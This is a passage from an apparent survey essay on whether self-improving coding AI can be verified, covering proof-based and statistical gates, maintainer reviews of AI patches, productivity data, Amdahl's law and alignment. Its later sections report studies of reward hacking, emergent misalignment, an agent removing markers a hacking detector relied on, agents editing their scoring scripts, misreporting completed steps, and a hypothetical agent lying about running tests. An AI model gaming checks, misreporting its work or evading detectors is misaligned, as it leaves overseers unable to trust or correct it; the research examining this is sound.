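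Requiring such a reference helps, but the specification behind it can be too weak. Vempaty and colleagues give the example of a function that should return the largest number in a list. If the specification requires only a non-negative result, the function can return 0 for the list 5, 3, 7. Their pipeline enforces the reference, yet 11% to 15% of its verified programs failed hidden tests. These failures could have causes other than a wrong specification, but the rate is high enough that developers should test verified programs too.

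### The Gödel machine

Schmidhuber's Gödel machine applies proof to the whole process of self-improvement. It has a set of axioms describing its hardware, its own code and its environment, and a utility function that scores how well it achieves its goals. While doing its ordinary work, it searches for a proof that some rewrite of its code would raise its expected utility, and that making the change now is better than continuing to search. It makes the rewrite only after finding such a proof.

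If the axioms are true, every rewrite raises expected utility. This would establish claim 2 without a benchmark if the utility function measures coding ability. A rewrite may also change the proof searcher, so the guarantee can cover changes to how the machine improves itself.

No such proof is currently available for a typical change to a language model or its scaffold. Take a new editing tool that replaces one piece of text in a file. A verifier could prove that the tool replaces that text and nothing else. To prove that the agent will solve more coding tasks with it, one would also need the following:

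- **A formal definition of success.** Each task would need a specification, and people would have to get all of those specifications right.
- **A model of future tasks.** "Expected" utility is an average over the situations the agent will meet, and nobody has axioms for what users will request next year.
- **A way to deduce the model's behaviour.** The output for a single prompt follows from the weights, but the only practical way to work it out is to run the model. That settles one prompt. A sorting loop has an invariant because its author had a reason for writing it that way, whereas nobody knows a comparable statement about billions of trained weights that would imply better code on new tasks.

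Retraining makes the last problem worse, because the proof must compare two such sets of weights. Some narrower changes are provable. For instance, if a scaffold keeps repeating the same file search, a programmer could store the result and prove that the answers stay the same. But most changes that raised scores in self-improvement experiments affected what the model read or how it searched, and their value depended on how the model responded.

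### Why no gate can always be right

Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Self-Improvement Problem* that no automatic gate, even one that uses something other than proofs, can correctly judge every proposed update for all possible programs.

They represent the current agent as a program p and a proposed replacement as a program q. J(p) is the true score of p, which may be impossible to compute. The gate V reads both programs and must always finish with an answer, 1 to accept or 0 to reject. It can have two desirable properties:

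- **Soundness:** if V(p, q) = 1, then J(q) > J(p). The gate never accepts a useless or harmful update.
- **Completeness:** if J(q) > J(p), then V(p, q) = 1. The gate never rejects a real improvement.

Theorem 1 states that no gate has both. The proof uses a very simple score. A program scores 1 if it eventually stops and outputs 1 when its input is 0, and it scores 0 otherwise. The argument then goes as follows:

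1. Suppose a sound and complete gate V exists. Let p be a program that always outputs 0, so its score is 0.
2. Write a candidate q that contains a copy of V and can obtain its own code. Kleene's recursion theorem, a standard result about programs that refer to themselves, guarantees that such a program exists.
3. When q runs, it uses V to find out whether the gate would accept q as a replacement for p. If the answer is yes, q outputs 0. If the answer is no, q outputs 1. V always finishes, so q does too.
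4. If V accepts q, then q outputs 0 and scores no higher than p, so V isn't sound.
5. If V rejects q, then q outputs 1 and is a real improvement, so V isn't complete.

V must do one or the other, so no sound and complete gate can exist.

Moser and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem about gates is nearly a restatement of Rice's 1953 theorem. Rice proved that no program can correctly decide, for every program, whether it has a given property of behaviour, unless all programs have the property or none do. Once p is fixed, "scores higher than p" is such a property. Their proof adds a specific candidate that defeats the gate. They extend the construction to the easier task of finding just one improvement among a generator's proposals, and show that a search program must still fail in some cases, even if it can read the generator's code.

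Adding randomness doesn't help. If a gate flipped coins but was right at least two thirds of the time on every pair of programs, another program could try every possible sequence of coin flips and take the majority answer, which would make it the perfect gate that Theorem 1 rules out. Keeping the gate's code secret makes the troublesome candidate harder to write, but the candidate still exists. The theorem doesn't apply to a gate that consults a person, because a person isn't a computable procedure in the model, though people could still judge incorrectly.

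Moser and colleagues describe the candidate as the formal counterpart of evaluator hacking. The comparison is reasonable for a model that adapts its behaviour to how a grader will respond, but the theorem explains little of the hacking observed in coding experiments. For example, a model that looks up a published fix exploits an ordinary gap in the environment, which a developer can close without contradicting any theorem.

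### What a time limit restores

The impossibility proof depends on programs being able to run for an unlimited time. Real self-improvement loops stop each test after a fixed time and consider a limited number of candidates, and Moser and colleagues recover a guarantee under those conditions.

A bounded score counts a success only if the program finishes within T steps. The search program considers at most B proposals and limits the time for generating each one. It runs each proposal for up to T steps and returns the first whose bounded score is higher than the current agent's. The search program always finishes, returns only a candidate that raises the bounded score, and finds an improvement if any of the B proposals is one.

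The self-referring candidate no longer works. It would have to run the search program inside itself, but that program takes more than T steps because it tests candidates for up to T steps each. The candidate therefore runs out of time and scores 0.

The guarantee covers only the bounded score, which can move in the opposite direction from the true one. In Proposition 2, Moser and colleagues construct a series of updates that raise the bounded score every time while lowering the true score. With ten tasks, version i solves the first i tasks immediately and gets the last i wrong. On the tasks in between, it waits until the time limit has passed and then gives the right answer. The versions compare as follows:

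| Version | Right, in time | Right, too late | Wrong | Bounded score | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| 1 | 1 | 8 | 1 | 1 | 9 |
| 2 | 2 | 6 | 2 | 2 | 8 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 7 |
| 4 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

A gate that perfectly measures the bounded score accepts all five updates, but the final version solves half as many tasks as the original. No candidate contains a reference to the gate or an attempt to deceive it.

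This is an extreme case, since the original agent never finishes anything in time, and a user who needs answers within the limit would prefer the final version. But a milder form could easily happen in a coding loop with a short time limit, where agents that rush would have an advantage over agents that investigate difficult bugs. Moser and colleagues recommend occasionally retesting with a longer time limit, which would reveal this kind of loss. The same construction should work for other things the gate doesn't measure. If each update fixed one tested feature and broke two untested ones, the score would rise while the software got worse, and a longer time limit wouldn't reveal the damage.

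### Gates that are sound but miss improvements

Theorem 1 still allows many useful gates, because it excludes only those that are both sound and complete over all programs. A gate that rejects everything is sound but useless. A compiler's type checker is a better example. It can guarantee that a program never adds a number to a piece of text, but it also rejects some programs that would have run without trouble. Programmers accept this because they can usually rewrite the rejected program.

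The Gödel machine is also sound but incomplete. For the simple score in Theorem 1, q can be an improvement because p runs forever and therefore scores 0. No procedure can list all the programs that run forever, but a computer could list every update with a valid proof by checking all possible proofs in order of length. Some improvements therefore have no proof. The machine must miss infinitely many, because if it missed only finitely many, someone could complete the list by adding them.

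Rice's theorem also doesn't conflict with statistical gates such as PACE, which are not claimed to judge unlimited behaviour for every possible program. Undecidability never arises on many ordinary tasks. If a programming puzzle returns True within a second, the solver's answer is correct, whatever the theorem implies about other programs.

### Limits on how much an agent may change

A gate can also fail because the agent has too many possible versions for the available evidence. Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025) analyse this in *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* using VC dimension, a standard measure of the capacity of a family of prediction rules. It is the largest number of examples for which the family can produce every possible pattern of yes-or-no answers. A family that can match any pattern on 1,000 examples will fit them even if the answers are random, so a perfect fit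 provides no evidence about the next example.

In one illustration, an agent classifies points on a line with polynomials and may raise the polynomial's degree whenever that improves its results on current data. Polynomials of degree d have a capacity of d + 1, so if nothing caps the degree, the capacity grows without limit, even though every increase can look like progress.

Their main theorem is about when an agent, given enough examples, will probably choose a rule almost as good as the best one available, whatever the source of the data. They prove that this can be guaranteed if and only if the family of all rules the agent could reach through its edits has finite capacity. Limiting the capacity of each version separately isn't enough, because the combined family can still have infinite capacity.

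They then propose a gate with two conditions:

1. The error on separate validation data must fall by at least 2ε + τ, where ε is the largest likely measurement error for any rule in the allowed family and τ is the required real gain.
2. The new version must stay within a family whose capacity has a fixed limit, set according to the amount of training data.

If ε is 3 percentage points and τ is 1, an edit is accepted only if the measured improvement is at least 7 points. Measurement error could account for 3 points in each version, or 6 in total, so at least 1 point is real. With high probability this holds for every accepted edit, even if the loop reuses the validation data. Since each accepted edit then lowers the true error rate by at least 1 point, an agent that starts at 30%, in a family whose best member has a 10% error rate, can make at most 20 accepted edits.

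For coding agents, the difficulty is the size of ε. Leaving out a constant factor, it is

√((K + log(1/δ)) / n),

where K is the capacity limit, n is the number of validation examples and δ is the accepted chance of failure. Consider scaffolds of 10,000 characters around a fixed model, and treat each scaffold as a rule that passes or fails each task. At eight bits per character there are at most 2⁸⁰⁰⁰⁰ of them, which limits K to 80,000. With 500 tasks the formula gives about 12.6, or 1,260 percentage points, so no improvement could ever pass. Reducing ε to 10 points would take about 8 million tasks. REUSE needs far fewer because it counts possible histories of accepted updates, not possible programs.

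An agent without the guarantee may still learn. Wang and colleagues point out that modern neural networks often do much better on new data than these worst-case bounds predict. Their theorem gives the conditions under which the guarantee holds for every possible source of data. A developer may reasonably rely on a separate test instead.

The promise also depends on strong assumptions. The examples must be independent and come from a source that doesn't change, but a coding agent's users may bring different work as the agent improves. The developer must fix the allowed family and the thresholds before looking at the validation data. If the agent changes several parts of itself at once, the capacity limit must cover all the combinations.

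Finally, the agent must not be able to weaken the gate. Wang and colleagues suggest making the gate unchangeable, enforcing it from outside, or requiring that every change to it preserve the same capacity limit. They acknowledge that the last option leads to a regress, since the rule that guards the gate also needs protection. An unchangeable gate still needs reliable evidence. The Darwin Gödel Machine's detector lost that evidence when an agent removed the markers the detector relied on.

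## Whether a coding gain carries over to useful software and wider ability

A fair comparison can show that a new version solves more coding tasks than its predecessor on the same budget. People almost always want such a gain because it might lead to software they can use, a model that is also better at other work, or faster progress in AI. There is less evidence about these outcomes than about test scores.

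### Patches that a maintainer would accept

In March 2026, METR reported a study in which four active maintainers, the people who look after a software project, reviewed 296 AI-written patches. Their three projects were from SWE-bench Verified and included scikit-learn (a machine learning library), Sphinx (which builds documentation) and pytest (which runs tests). Five models from 2024 and 2025 had written the patches, and 265 of the patches had passed the benchmark's tests. METR didn't tell the maintainers whether a person or a model had written each patch. The maintainers either accepted a patch or requested changes. METR told them to ignore missing tests, which helped the models.

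The maintainers also reviewed 47 of the original human patches and accepted only 68%, although the projects had accepted all of them at the time. They rated the average human patch as about 90% of the way to acceptable, so whether a nearly acceptable patch gets accepted seems to depend partly on who reviews it. METR therefore divides every acceptance rate by 0.68. A model whose patches the maintainers accept on 34% of tasks gets an adjusted score of 50%.

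After this adjustment, the maintainers' scores averaged 24.2 points below the test scores. METR concludes that maintainers would reject roughly half of the passing patches. Without the adjustment, the gap is 34.9 points.

The estimate of "roughly half" is less precise than the 24.2 suggests. By METR's figures, the maintainers accepted a little over a third of the AI patches that had passed, compared with 68% of the human ones. The human rate was measured on 47 patches, so it has a standard error of about 7 points, which METR's confidence intervals leave out. The adjusted share of passing AI patches that maintainers would reject is about a third if the true human rate is 55%, and over half if it is 81%.

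Some rejected patches didn't fix the reported problem or broke other code, so they were false passes of the familiar kind. Others worked but had poor code quality, for example because they were verbose or ignored the project's conventions. Claude Opus 4 passed the tests on 60 of the 95 tasks, nine more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but the maintainers accepted hardly any more of its patches. Much of the improvement came from attempts that had previously failed the tests and now failed only on quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed on only three more tasks than Opus 4. Its main advance was better code, which the maintainers noticed but the test results mostly didn't reflect.

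For self-improvement, the size of the gap matters less than whether it grows. If maintainers always accepted half of the passing patches, a model whose score rose from 40% to 60% would go from 20% to 30% acceptable patches, still a 50% increase. METR has only weak evidence that the gap is growing. Test scores rose 9.6 points a year faster than maintainers' scores, with a standard error of 5.5. Among models that held the top score when they came out, the difference was 4.1 points with a standard error of 12.1, and for scikit-learn alone, maintainers' scores rose faster.

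METR does not present these results as a limit on what the models can do. Each agent submitted one patch without seeing the maintainer's comments, whereas a human developer would normally revise and resubmit. Better prompting might also resolve many of the complaints about style, and the newest model in the study is a year old. METR also assumed that maintainers would reject every patch that fails the tests. When it checked 31 such patches, covering 27 issues, it found one issue where the tests had wrongly failed a patch. Aggarwal and Hu's work on overly strict tests suggests that there may be more such cases.

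### Code that the agent has to live with

A patch that a maintainer accepts can still make later work harder. The benchmark by Zeng and colleagues has agents build on their own code. Each of its 69 tasks is a chain of 5 to 15 large requests, and each request starts from the code the agent left after the previous one. In one task, the agent writes an interpreter for the programming language Lua 5.1, then updates it version by version to Lua 5.5. Every request has a time limit of two to four hours.

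Claude Opus 5.5, the best of nine models, passed 56.8% of the individual steps but completed a whole chain in only 18.5% of attempts. There were 38 tasks that no model ever completed.

Long chains of steps are hard to complete even if the agents' code does not deteriorate as it grows. If every step had an independent 56.8% chance of success, an agent would complete an eight-step task about 1% of the time. Agents actually complete such tasks much more often because their successes cluster. Across all the models, agents passed 70.2% of the steps that followed a passed step and 14.1% of those that followed a failed one.

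Bad early code could explain that clustering, but so could some tasks being harder than others from beginning to end. Most of the tests also recheck earlier behaviour, so a single unrepaired fault can make every later step fail. Separating these causes would require starting agents partway through a chain from a known good solution, which Zeng and colleagues leave for future work.

The share of steps passed fell from 40.7% in the first fifth of a chain to 27.8% in the last, which is some sign of real decline. In tasks that begin with an empty folder, the later requests even involve less new code than the first.

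A user could not have relied on the agents' own reports to learn of these failures. When an agent declared a step complete and mentioned no problems, it had failed the step 57% of the time, compared with 65% for all steps. Claude Opus 5.5's reports were more useful. It had failed 26% of the steps it declared complete without mentioning problems, compared with 43% of all its steps. Neither this benchmark nor METR's study measured whether the code was secure.

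### More code, slightly more software

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, tracked more than 100,000 GitHub developers after they adopted AI tools. They matched each adopter with a developer who had been similarly active in the same week a year earlier, because by 2025 many people who appeared not to use AI were using it privately. The table gives the combined effect of three kinds of tool: autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and autonomous agents that work on a task alone and return a result. A commit is a saved set of related changes, and a release is a version packaged for users.

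| Activity | Level after adoption, relative to no AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

The first and last rows don't cover quite the same tools. Eastwood points out in *AI boosts worker productivity* that the researchers did not calculate an effect on releases for autonomous agents, which can't release software themselves. Without those agents, commits rose by 140% instead of 180%, still far more than the 30% rise in releases.

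Demirer and colleagues attribute the decline to the work that people still do, such as reviewing changes and preparing releases. They estimate an "elasticity of substitution" of 0.25 between AI output and human effort, which means that extra code is a poor replacement for missing human work. A simplified version of their model shows how severe this is. Let c be the amount of code and h the human effort on the next stage, both set to 1 before AI arrives, and give them equal weight. With an elasticity of 0.25, output is

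(½c⁻³ + ½h⁻³)^(−1/3).

If h stays at 1, doubling the code raises output by 21%. Ten times as much code raises it by 26%, and no amount of code can raise it further. The full model stacks several such stages, so the losses build up.

By this account, a better coding model helps most if its code needs less review. Benchmarks like SWE-bench don't measure how much review code needs, and the maintainers' complaints suggest that models could improve on this.

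The data are observational, so some developers may have adopted AI tools just as they were starting something ambitious. The researchers tried to rule this out by matching on the previous 12 weeks' activity and by running the same analysis on coding tools without AI. A count of releases also doesn't measure how much each one contains. If developers put three times as many features into each release, their output could grow a lot without the count changing. The study doesn't cover software that companies build for internal use.

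App store data can be used to measure how much people use new software, rather than how much developers produce. The number of new apps increased in most of the four marketplaces that Demirer and colleagues examined, but total use of new apps in their first three months didn't rise in any of them. A growing share of new apps attracted almost no users. The extra apps may be poor, or people may not have found them yet, and we can't tell from the data which is true.

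### What code training does for mathematics

Absolute Zero, the self-play system that learns from small Python exercises of its own making, provides a test of transfer to another subject. Zhao and colleagues gave the models six sets of maths problems before and after training:

| Starting model | Maths before | Maths after | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder, 3 billion parameters | 18.8 | 26.5 | 7.7 |
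| Qwen2.5-Coder, 7 billion | 23.9 | 39.1 | 15.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, 14 billion | 20.2 | 43.0 | 22.8 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 27.5 | 38.4 | 10.9 |
| Llama-3.1, 8 billion | 3.4 | 6.8 | 3.4 |

Every model improved, and the Qwen models all gained more in maths than in coding, although their training contained no maths problems as such. Zhao and colleagues report that six other models, which had trained on human-written coding problems, gained an average of only 0.65 points in maths.

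That contrast overstates self-play's advantage. Four of the six comparison models started from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which was already trained to follow instructions and scored 37.0 in maths before any coding practice. They had less room to improve, and three of them got slightly worse. The other two started from the same 7-billion-parameter coder model as Absolute Zero and gained 3.6 and 4.6 points. Self-play's gain of 15.2 points is still much larger, but it is fairer to compare it with about 4 points, not 0.65.

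The Instruct model's score is also a reason to doubt what the self-play models learned. After self-play, the two 7-billion-parameter models reached 38.4 and 39.1, only a little above the score from ordinary instruction training. And before self-play, the 14-billion-parameter coder model scored lower than the 7-billion one, which is odd if the tests measured how much maths each model knew. It's likely that the starting models knew more maths than they could show and that self-play taught them to work through a problem and present an answer. If so, the steep rise in gains with model size partly reflects how much ability was unused before self-play.

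Transfer also occurs when a model trains on maths. Open-Reasoner-Zero started from the same general 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and trained on 57,000 maths problems. It gained 14.1 points in maths and 3.6 in coding, while self-play on code produced gains of 10.9 and 3.2. Maths scores rose more than three times as much as coding scores whichever subject the model practised, which fits the idea that the starting model had unused ability in maths. Random rewards alone raised another Qwen model's maths score by more than 20 points, so a random-reward control would help show how much of the 15.2-point gain depends on the rewards being correct.

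These results still give some support to claim 4, that a model trained on checked code becomes more capable outside coding, but maths is the field closest to coding. Rewritten scaffolds have also had mixed results outside the tasks used to improve them. SICA gained almost nothing on hard maths and science questions, while Srikanth and colleagues' agents clearly improved on a weather forecasting program.

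### Which other work has cheap checks

An easy way to extend verified improvement beyond coding is to find other problems where a computer can score the answer. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) describes a system for doing this. Gemini models propose programs, an evaluator runs and scores each one, and the better programs go into the prompts for the next round.

AlphaEvolve found a way to arrange 593 equal spheres in 11 dimensions so that they all touch a central sphere without overlapping, a new record. The arrangement was hard to find, but checking it only requires calculating the distance between each of the 175,528 pairs of spheres. Circuit design and data-centre job scheduling also suit the method, because software can verify a circuit and measure how much computing capacity a schedule wastes.

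Advice is very different from code, because someone who asks whether to change jobs may not learn for years how the decision turned out, and never learns what would have happened otherwise. A two-year team project gives only one result, at the end, while a training run needs thousands. In both cases people also disagree about what a good outcome is, so several of Wei's conditions for easy training are not met.

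Research taste, the ability to choose which questions and experiments are worth pursuing, has the same problem. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) describes an attempt to measure a small part of it. The company took 129 moments from real research sessions where the researcher had taken an unhelpful direction. It showed its own Claude models the work up to each point and asked what they would do next. Another Claude, which could see how the session had ended, then judged whether the model's suggestion was better than the researcher's choice.

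The best model's suggestion won 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026, but Anthropic chose moments when the human had done badly. On 127 moments when the human's move was already strong, the models won only about 20% of the time. A model also judged every suggestion, whereas a coding task would have a test result.

Research is much easier to automate when it has a fixed score. In another Anthropic experiment, Claude-based agents worked on using a weak model to train a stronger one. Performance had a known floor and ceiling. Two human researchers closed about 23% of that gap in a week, and the agents closed 97% in a combined 800 hours. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result didn't transfer cleanly to production-scale models.

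### Speeding up AI development

A computer can run and time many of the jobs in AI development, so they are a natural place to look for self-improvement that matters. AlphaEvolve, which uses Gemini models, found a better way to divide up a large matrix multiplication that Gemini's training repeats constantly. This made the routine, or kernel, 23% faster and cut Gemini's training time by 1%. Gemini models had improved the process that trains Gemini models, and Google could confirm the gain by timing it.

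The drop from 23% to 1% follows from Amdahl's law, a rule about computer speed. If a share f of the total time goes on one component, and that component becomes k times as fast, the whole process becomes

1 / ((1 − f) + f/k)

times as fast. Working backwards, a kernel running 1.23 times as fast must have taken about 5% of the training time to save 1% of it. (A DeepMind researcher quoted in VentureBeat's *Meet AlphaEvolve, the Google AI that writes its own code* spoke of improving the kernel's running time by 23%. If that means 23% less time, the share was about 4%.) Either way, a kernel that took no time at all would have cut training time by only about 5%.

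Whenever Anthropic releases a model, it gives the model code that trains a small AI system and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged a speedup of about 3 times in May 2025. By April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview was reaching about 52 times. Anthropic estimates that a skilled human researcher needs four to eight hours to reach a speedup of 4 times.

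Since the task stays the same, this is good evidence that the later model is better at optimising code. But Anthropic warns that the 52-fold figure isn't a real-world training speedup and depends heavily on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves. Code that engineers have already tuned for years would leave much less room.

Even if a component of real AI research did become 52 times as fast, Amdahl's law would limit the benefit:

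| Share of the work that speeds up | That part 3 times as fast | That part 52 times as fast | That part instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.03 | 1.05 | 1.05 |
| 40% | 1.36 | 1.65 | 1.67 |
| 80% | 2.14 | 4.64 | 5.00 |
| 95% | 2.73 | 14.6 | 20.0 |

Suppose writing and tuning code takes up 40% of a research project, and the rest goes on choosing experiments, waiting for them to run and interpreting the results. Going from 3 to 52 times as fast at coding then speeds up the whole project by only about a fifth. If coding takes up 95% of the project, the same improvement makes the whole project more than five times as fast. The dispute about AI speeding up its own development is therefore largely about how much of the research is coding.

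Anthropic reports that its typical engineer merged 8 times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, and that human review of that code became a bottleneck of the kind the law predicts. It says the eightfold increase is "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity. In a March 2026 poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent estimated producing about 4 times as much with Mythos Preview as without AI, and Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower.

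In its July 2026 assessment of Claude Opus 5, Anthropic concluded that the model did not cross its threshold for "dramatic AI-attributable acceleration" and was not close to substituting for its research scientists and engineers. A company can fall short of that threshold and still be moving considerably faster than before, and Anthropic was judging its own model against its own threshold. But it had already published the 52-fold result, so it evidently doesn't read that result as a sign of dramatic acceleration overall.

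Measured progress in the models is hard to interpret. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, a commentary on Mythos Preview, discusses Anthropic's estimates on a capability index that combines many benchmarks. If the trend changes at Claude Opus 4.5, progress afterwards is 1.86 times as fast as before. If it changes one model later, at Opus 4.6, the figure is 4.28. The estimate more than doubles when the starting point moves by one model because it depends mostly on the jump to Mythos Preview. Even a firm estimate wouldn't show what caused the speedup. Attributing it to AI would require estimating how fast the company would have moved without AI, with the same staff and computing power.

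### The optimists' reply

Optimists can accept Amdahl's law but deny that the shares are fixed, as Anthropic does in *When AI builds itself*. Anthropic says that breakthrough ideas come years apart and that most progress consists of scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, which Claude already does well. If people spend most of their time on the small share of the work that sets direction, each can steer far more research than before. Research taste may also be an ordinary ability that models eventually acquire.

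The range of problems that can be scored automatically is growing too. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reports that by May 2026 the system had helped cut errors in detecting genetic variants by 30%. It had also raised the share of cases where a model could find a workable solution to a power-grid problem from 14% to over 88%. These are the company's own figures, but they come from fields far from software benchmarks.

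People build checks by writing code, so a model that codes better can write better simulators, test suites and measuring tools. Developers can then use those to train the next model on problems that nobody could score before. Some of this already happens. In one of Zeng and colleagues' tasks, a successful agent built an independent testing tool for secure connections and fixed the bugs it exposed, while an agent that failed had tested against only one existing program. Anthropic also calculated that an automatic Claude review of every code change would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its website.

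That reply holds for the work of writing checks, but less well for knowing what to check. The check in the genetics example needed a reference for what counts as an error, and the one in the power-grid example needed the grid's physical limits. Scientists and engineers had established both long before AlphaEvolve. A model can write a simulator of a new drug's effects in an afternoon, but finding out whether the simulator is right requires giving the drug to patients and waiting for the results.

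## What execution results can show about alignment

Alignment is the last of the five claims people make when they call self-improvement verified. It concerns what the model is trying to achieve and how it acts in situations nobody has tested, whereas a test suite shows what a program written by the model did when tested.

Suppose agents A and B submit identical patches for the same 100 tasks. Agent A worked only in the folder the user gave it and listed what it hadn't checked. Agent B opened a password file against its instructions and claimed to have run tests it hadn't run. Their pass rates are the same because the scoring tests ran only on the finished patches. A log of every command would expose B, but not an agent that behaves like A whenever it thinks it is being logged.

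Several experiments have found that coding practice can change a model's conduct as well as its coding ability. Developers who verify a coding gain therefore cannot assume that the model's conduct has stayed the same.

### Insecure code

In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for ordinary code and the assistant supplies code with security holes without warning the user. They then asked the model eight open questions unrelated to code, such as how to make money quickly. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, report that about 20% of the fine-tuned model's answers were misaligned, rising to 65% when the prompts resembled a coding task. Models trained this way praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice. Researchers call this spread from one narrow kind of bad behaviour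 to many others "emergent misalignment".

Training on secure code written for the same requests had no such effect. On the standard questions, training on a dataset in which the user asked for vulnerable code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a security course, had no such effect either. The assistant's code in that dataset was identical to the code in the original, so any test suite would give the same results on both, even though training on the original produced a broadly misaligned model and training on the other mostly didn't.

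*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) identifies a small set of directions in a model's internal activity that exist before it is fine-tuned on bad code. Removing them throughout training cut broad misalignment from 27.7% to zero, and adding them to the original model produced misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time. The fine-tuning therefore seems to strengthen a persona that the model could already adopt.

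No developer would train a model on insecure code alone. *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026) lists replications with other data, including bad medical advice. But it cites an objection by Minder and colleagues, who argue that such narrow datasets are an unrealistic stand-in for full training and recommend mixing in harmless data.

Dubiński and colleagues mixed insecure code with other training data, which mostly hid the misalignment. Even when insecure code made up 90% of the mix, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to the standard questions less than 0.4% of the time. When a system prompt told it to write each answer as a Python string, the rate was 25%. With the same prompt, the rate was still 22% when insecure code made up only 20% of the mix.

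The standard questions can also miss changes that don't depend on such a cue. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) compares 104 fine-tuned models, made from eight starting models and 13 datasets. In one case, training on insecure code left the score on Betley's eight questions at 0.00 but shifted a measure of discrimination by 0.18. Across the 104 models, the eight-question score tracked the overall size of the behaviour change fairly well but left 40.5% of the variation in the pattern of behaviours unexplained.

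### From reward hacking to other misconduct

Reward hacking is a more realistic starting point, because it can arise in ordinary training on test results. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (Anthropic, November 2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues told a model about certain hacks, either in its prompt or in documents during earlier training. They then trained it with reinforcement learning on Anthropic's coding environments, where those hacks worked. After learning to hack, the model also misbehaved on evaluations unrelated to the coding tasks.

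Dubiński and colleagues summarise how well two remedies worked in that study. The first, safety training based on human feedback with chat-style prompts, removed the misalignment on chat-like evaluations, so a developer who looked only at those results would have thought the problem solved. But up to 70% of the misalignment remained on some tests where the model acted as an agent.

The second remedy, inoculation prompting, changed the training instructions to tell the model that hacking was acceptable. This reduced emergent misalignment by 75% to 90%, and Anthropic has started using the technique to train Claude. MacDiarmid and colleagues suggest that it works by breaking an association between hacking and being a bad actor that the model learned from human text. As in the security-course control, the same behaviour has different effects depending on what it implies about the model.

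Inoculation may also leave some misalignment behind. When Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code with the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant", the model answered normally without a system prompt. But it gave misaligned answers again when it received harmless instructions, such as to be direct and honest. In separate experiments where models learned to give obviously wrong answers to trivia questions, the problem was smaller when the model trained on its own outputs or on written-out reasoning. Anthropic's models probably train on their own outputs and certainly train on written-out reasoning, so they may be less affected. Dubiński and colleagues didn't test reinforcement learning.

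#### A partial replication

Anthropic's results came from its own models and private environments. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, repeated the experiment at the UK AI Security Institute with four open models: Olmo 3 with 7 and 32 billion parameters, and GPT-OSS with 20 and 120 billion. They trained the models on programming-contest problems with three deliberate loopholes in the grading, and ran the same training with the loopholes closed for comparison.

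When the prompt described the loopholes but prohibited exploiting them, all four models still learned to exploit them under most training settings. When the only information about the loopholes came from documents, both Olmo models learned to exploit them and neither GPT-OSS model did.

Misalignment was much less consistent. Golechha and colleagues' main score matches a plain average of six evaluations. Among the models that had only read documents, the highest score was 12.8%, for a run of the smaller Olmo model. That model misbehaved 65% of the time on one evaluation, Frame Colleague, which contributes nearly 11 of the 12.8 points. It gave misaligned answers to Betley's questions 2.5% of the time. The comparison model had also drifted slightly towards misalignment, so the effect of hacking was less clear than it appears from the score.

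In two of the four models, training on documents about hacking raised the misalignment score before any reinforcement learning, an effect Anthropic hadn't found. Comparing a model that learned to hack with the original model would therefore overstate the effect of hacking itself. When the documents were combined with the prompt, the misalignment score of the largest GPT-OSS model fell.

*Shallow Beliefs* (2026) describes another attempt to prevent emergent misalignment. Its models were trained first on about 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour, then on 103 contest problems with deliberately wrong tests. The documents did not prevent the misalignment.

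These studies show that rewarding hacks can worsen a model's behavior outside coding, but doesn't always. The outcome seems to depend on the model, what its training data contains about hacking, and how its instructions describe the hack, none of which a pass rate shows.

### Conduct in self-improving agents

Agents that rewrite their scaffolds keep the same weights, but their behaviour can still change in ways that nobody selected for. Srikanth and colleagues tested this with the research agents whose coding gains had carried over to new benchmarks. They asked the agents to write fast routines for graphics processors, a kind of task the search had never used. The agents saw only how fast each routine ran by itself. The researchers then put the routines into the training programs of three neural networks and measured how much of the speedup survived. They used the lost speedup as their measure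 of reward hacking.

The starting agent hacked in 21 of 38 cases (55%), the agent from step 47 in 15 (39%) and the final agent in 12 (32%). The agent developed by hand also hacked in 15. The drop from 21 to 12 during the search is about two standard errors if the cases are independent, but they aren't entirely, because they share three training programs. The final agent hacked in only three fewer cases than the handmade one, a difference that could easily be chance.

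The result is encouraging, since a loop that selects for scores might be expected to produce more hacking. But a routine that is fast on its own but slow in use may be an honest mistake, so some of the improvement could be better engineering. Srikanth and colleagues don't know which rewrites caused the improvement. One possible cause is that the loop graded agents on private data. Another is that the final agent's prompts remind the model that hidden data will determine its score.

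One rewrite affected the grading itself. A task's scoring script crashed on all its test cases whenever one failed, and the final agent includes a patch that prevents this. Srikanth and colleagues point out that the system repaired the fault instead of exploiting it. However, the patch probably raised the agent's grade, so it would have served an agent optimizing only for its score too. The agent's ability to change how its work was scored is also worrying, even if this change was a good one.

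#### When learning from feedback makes an agent less safe

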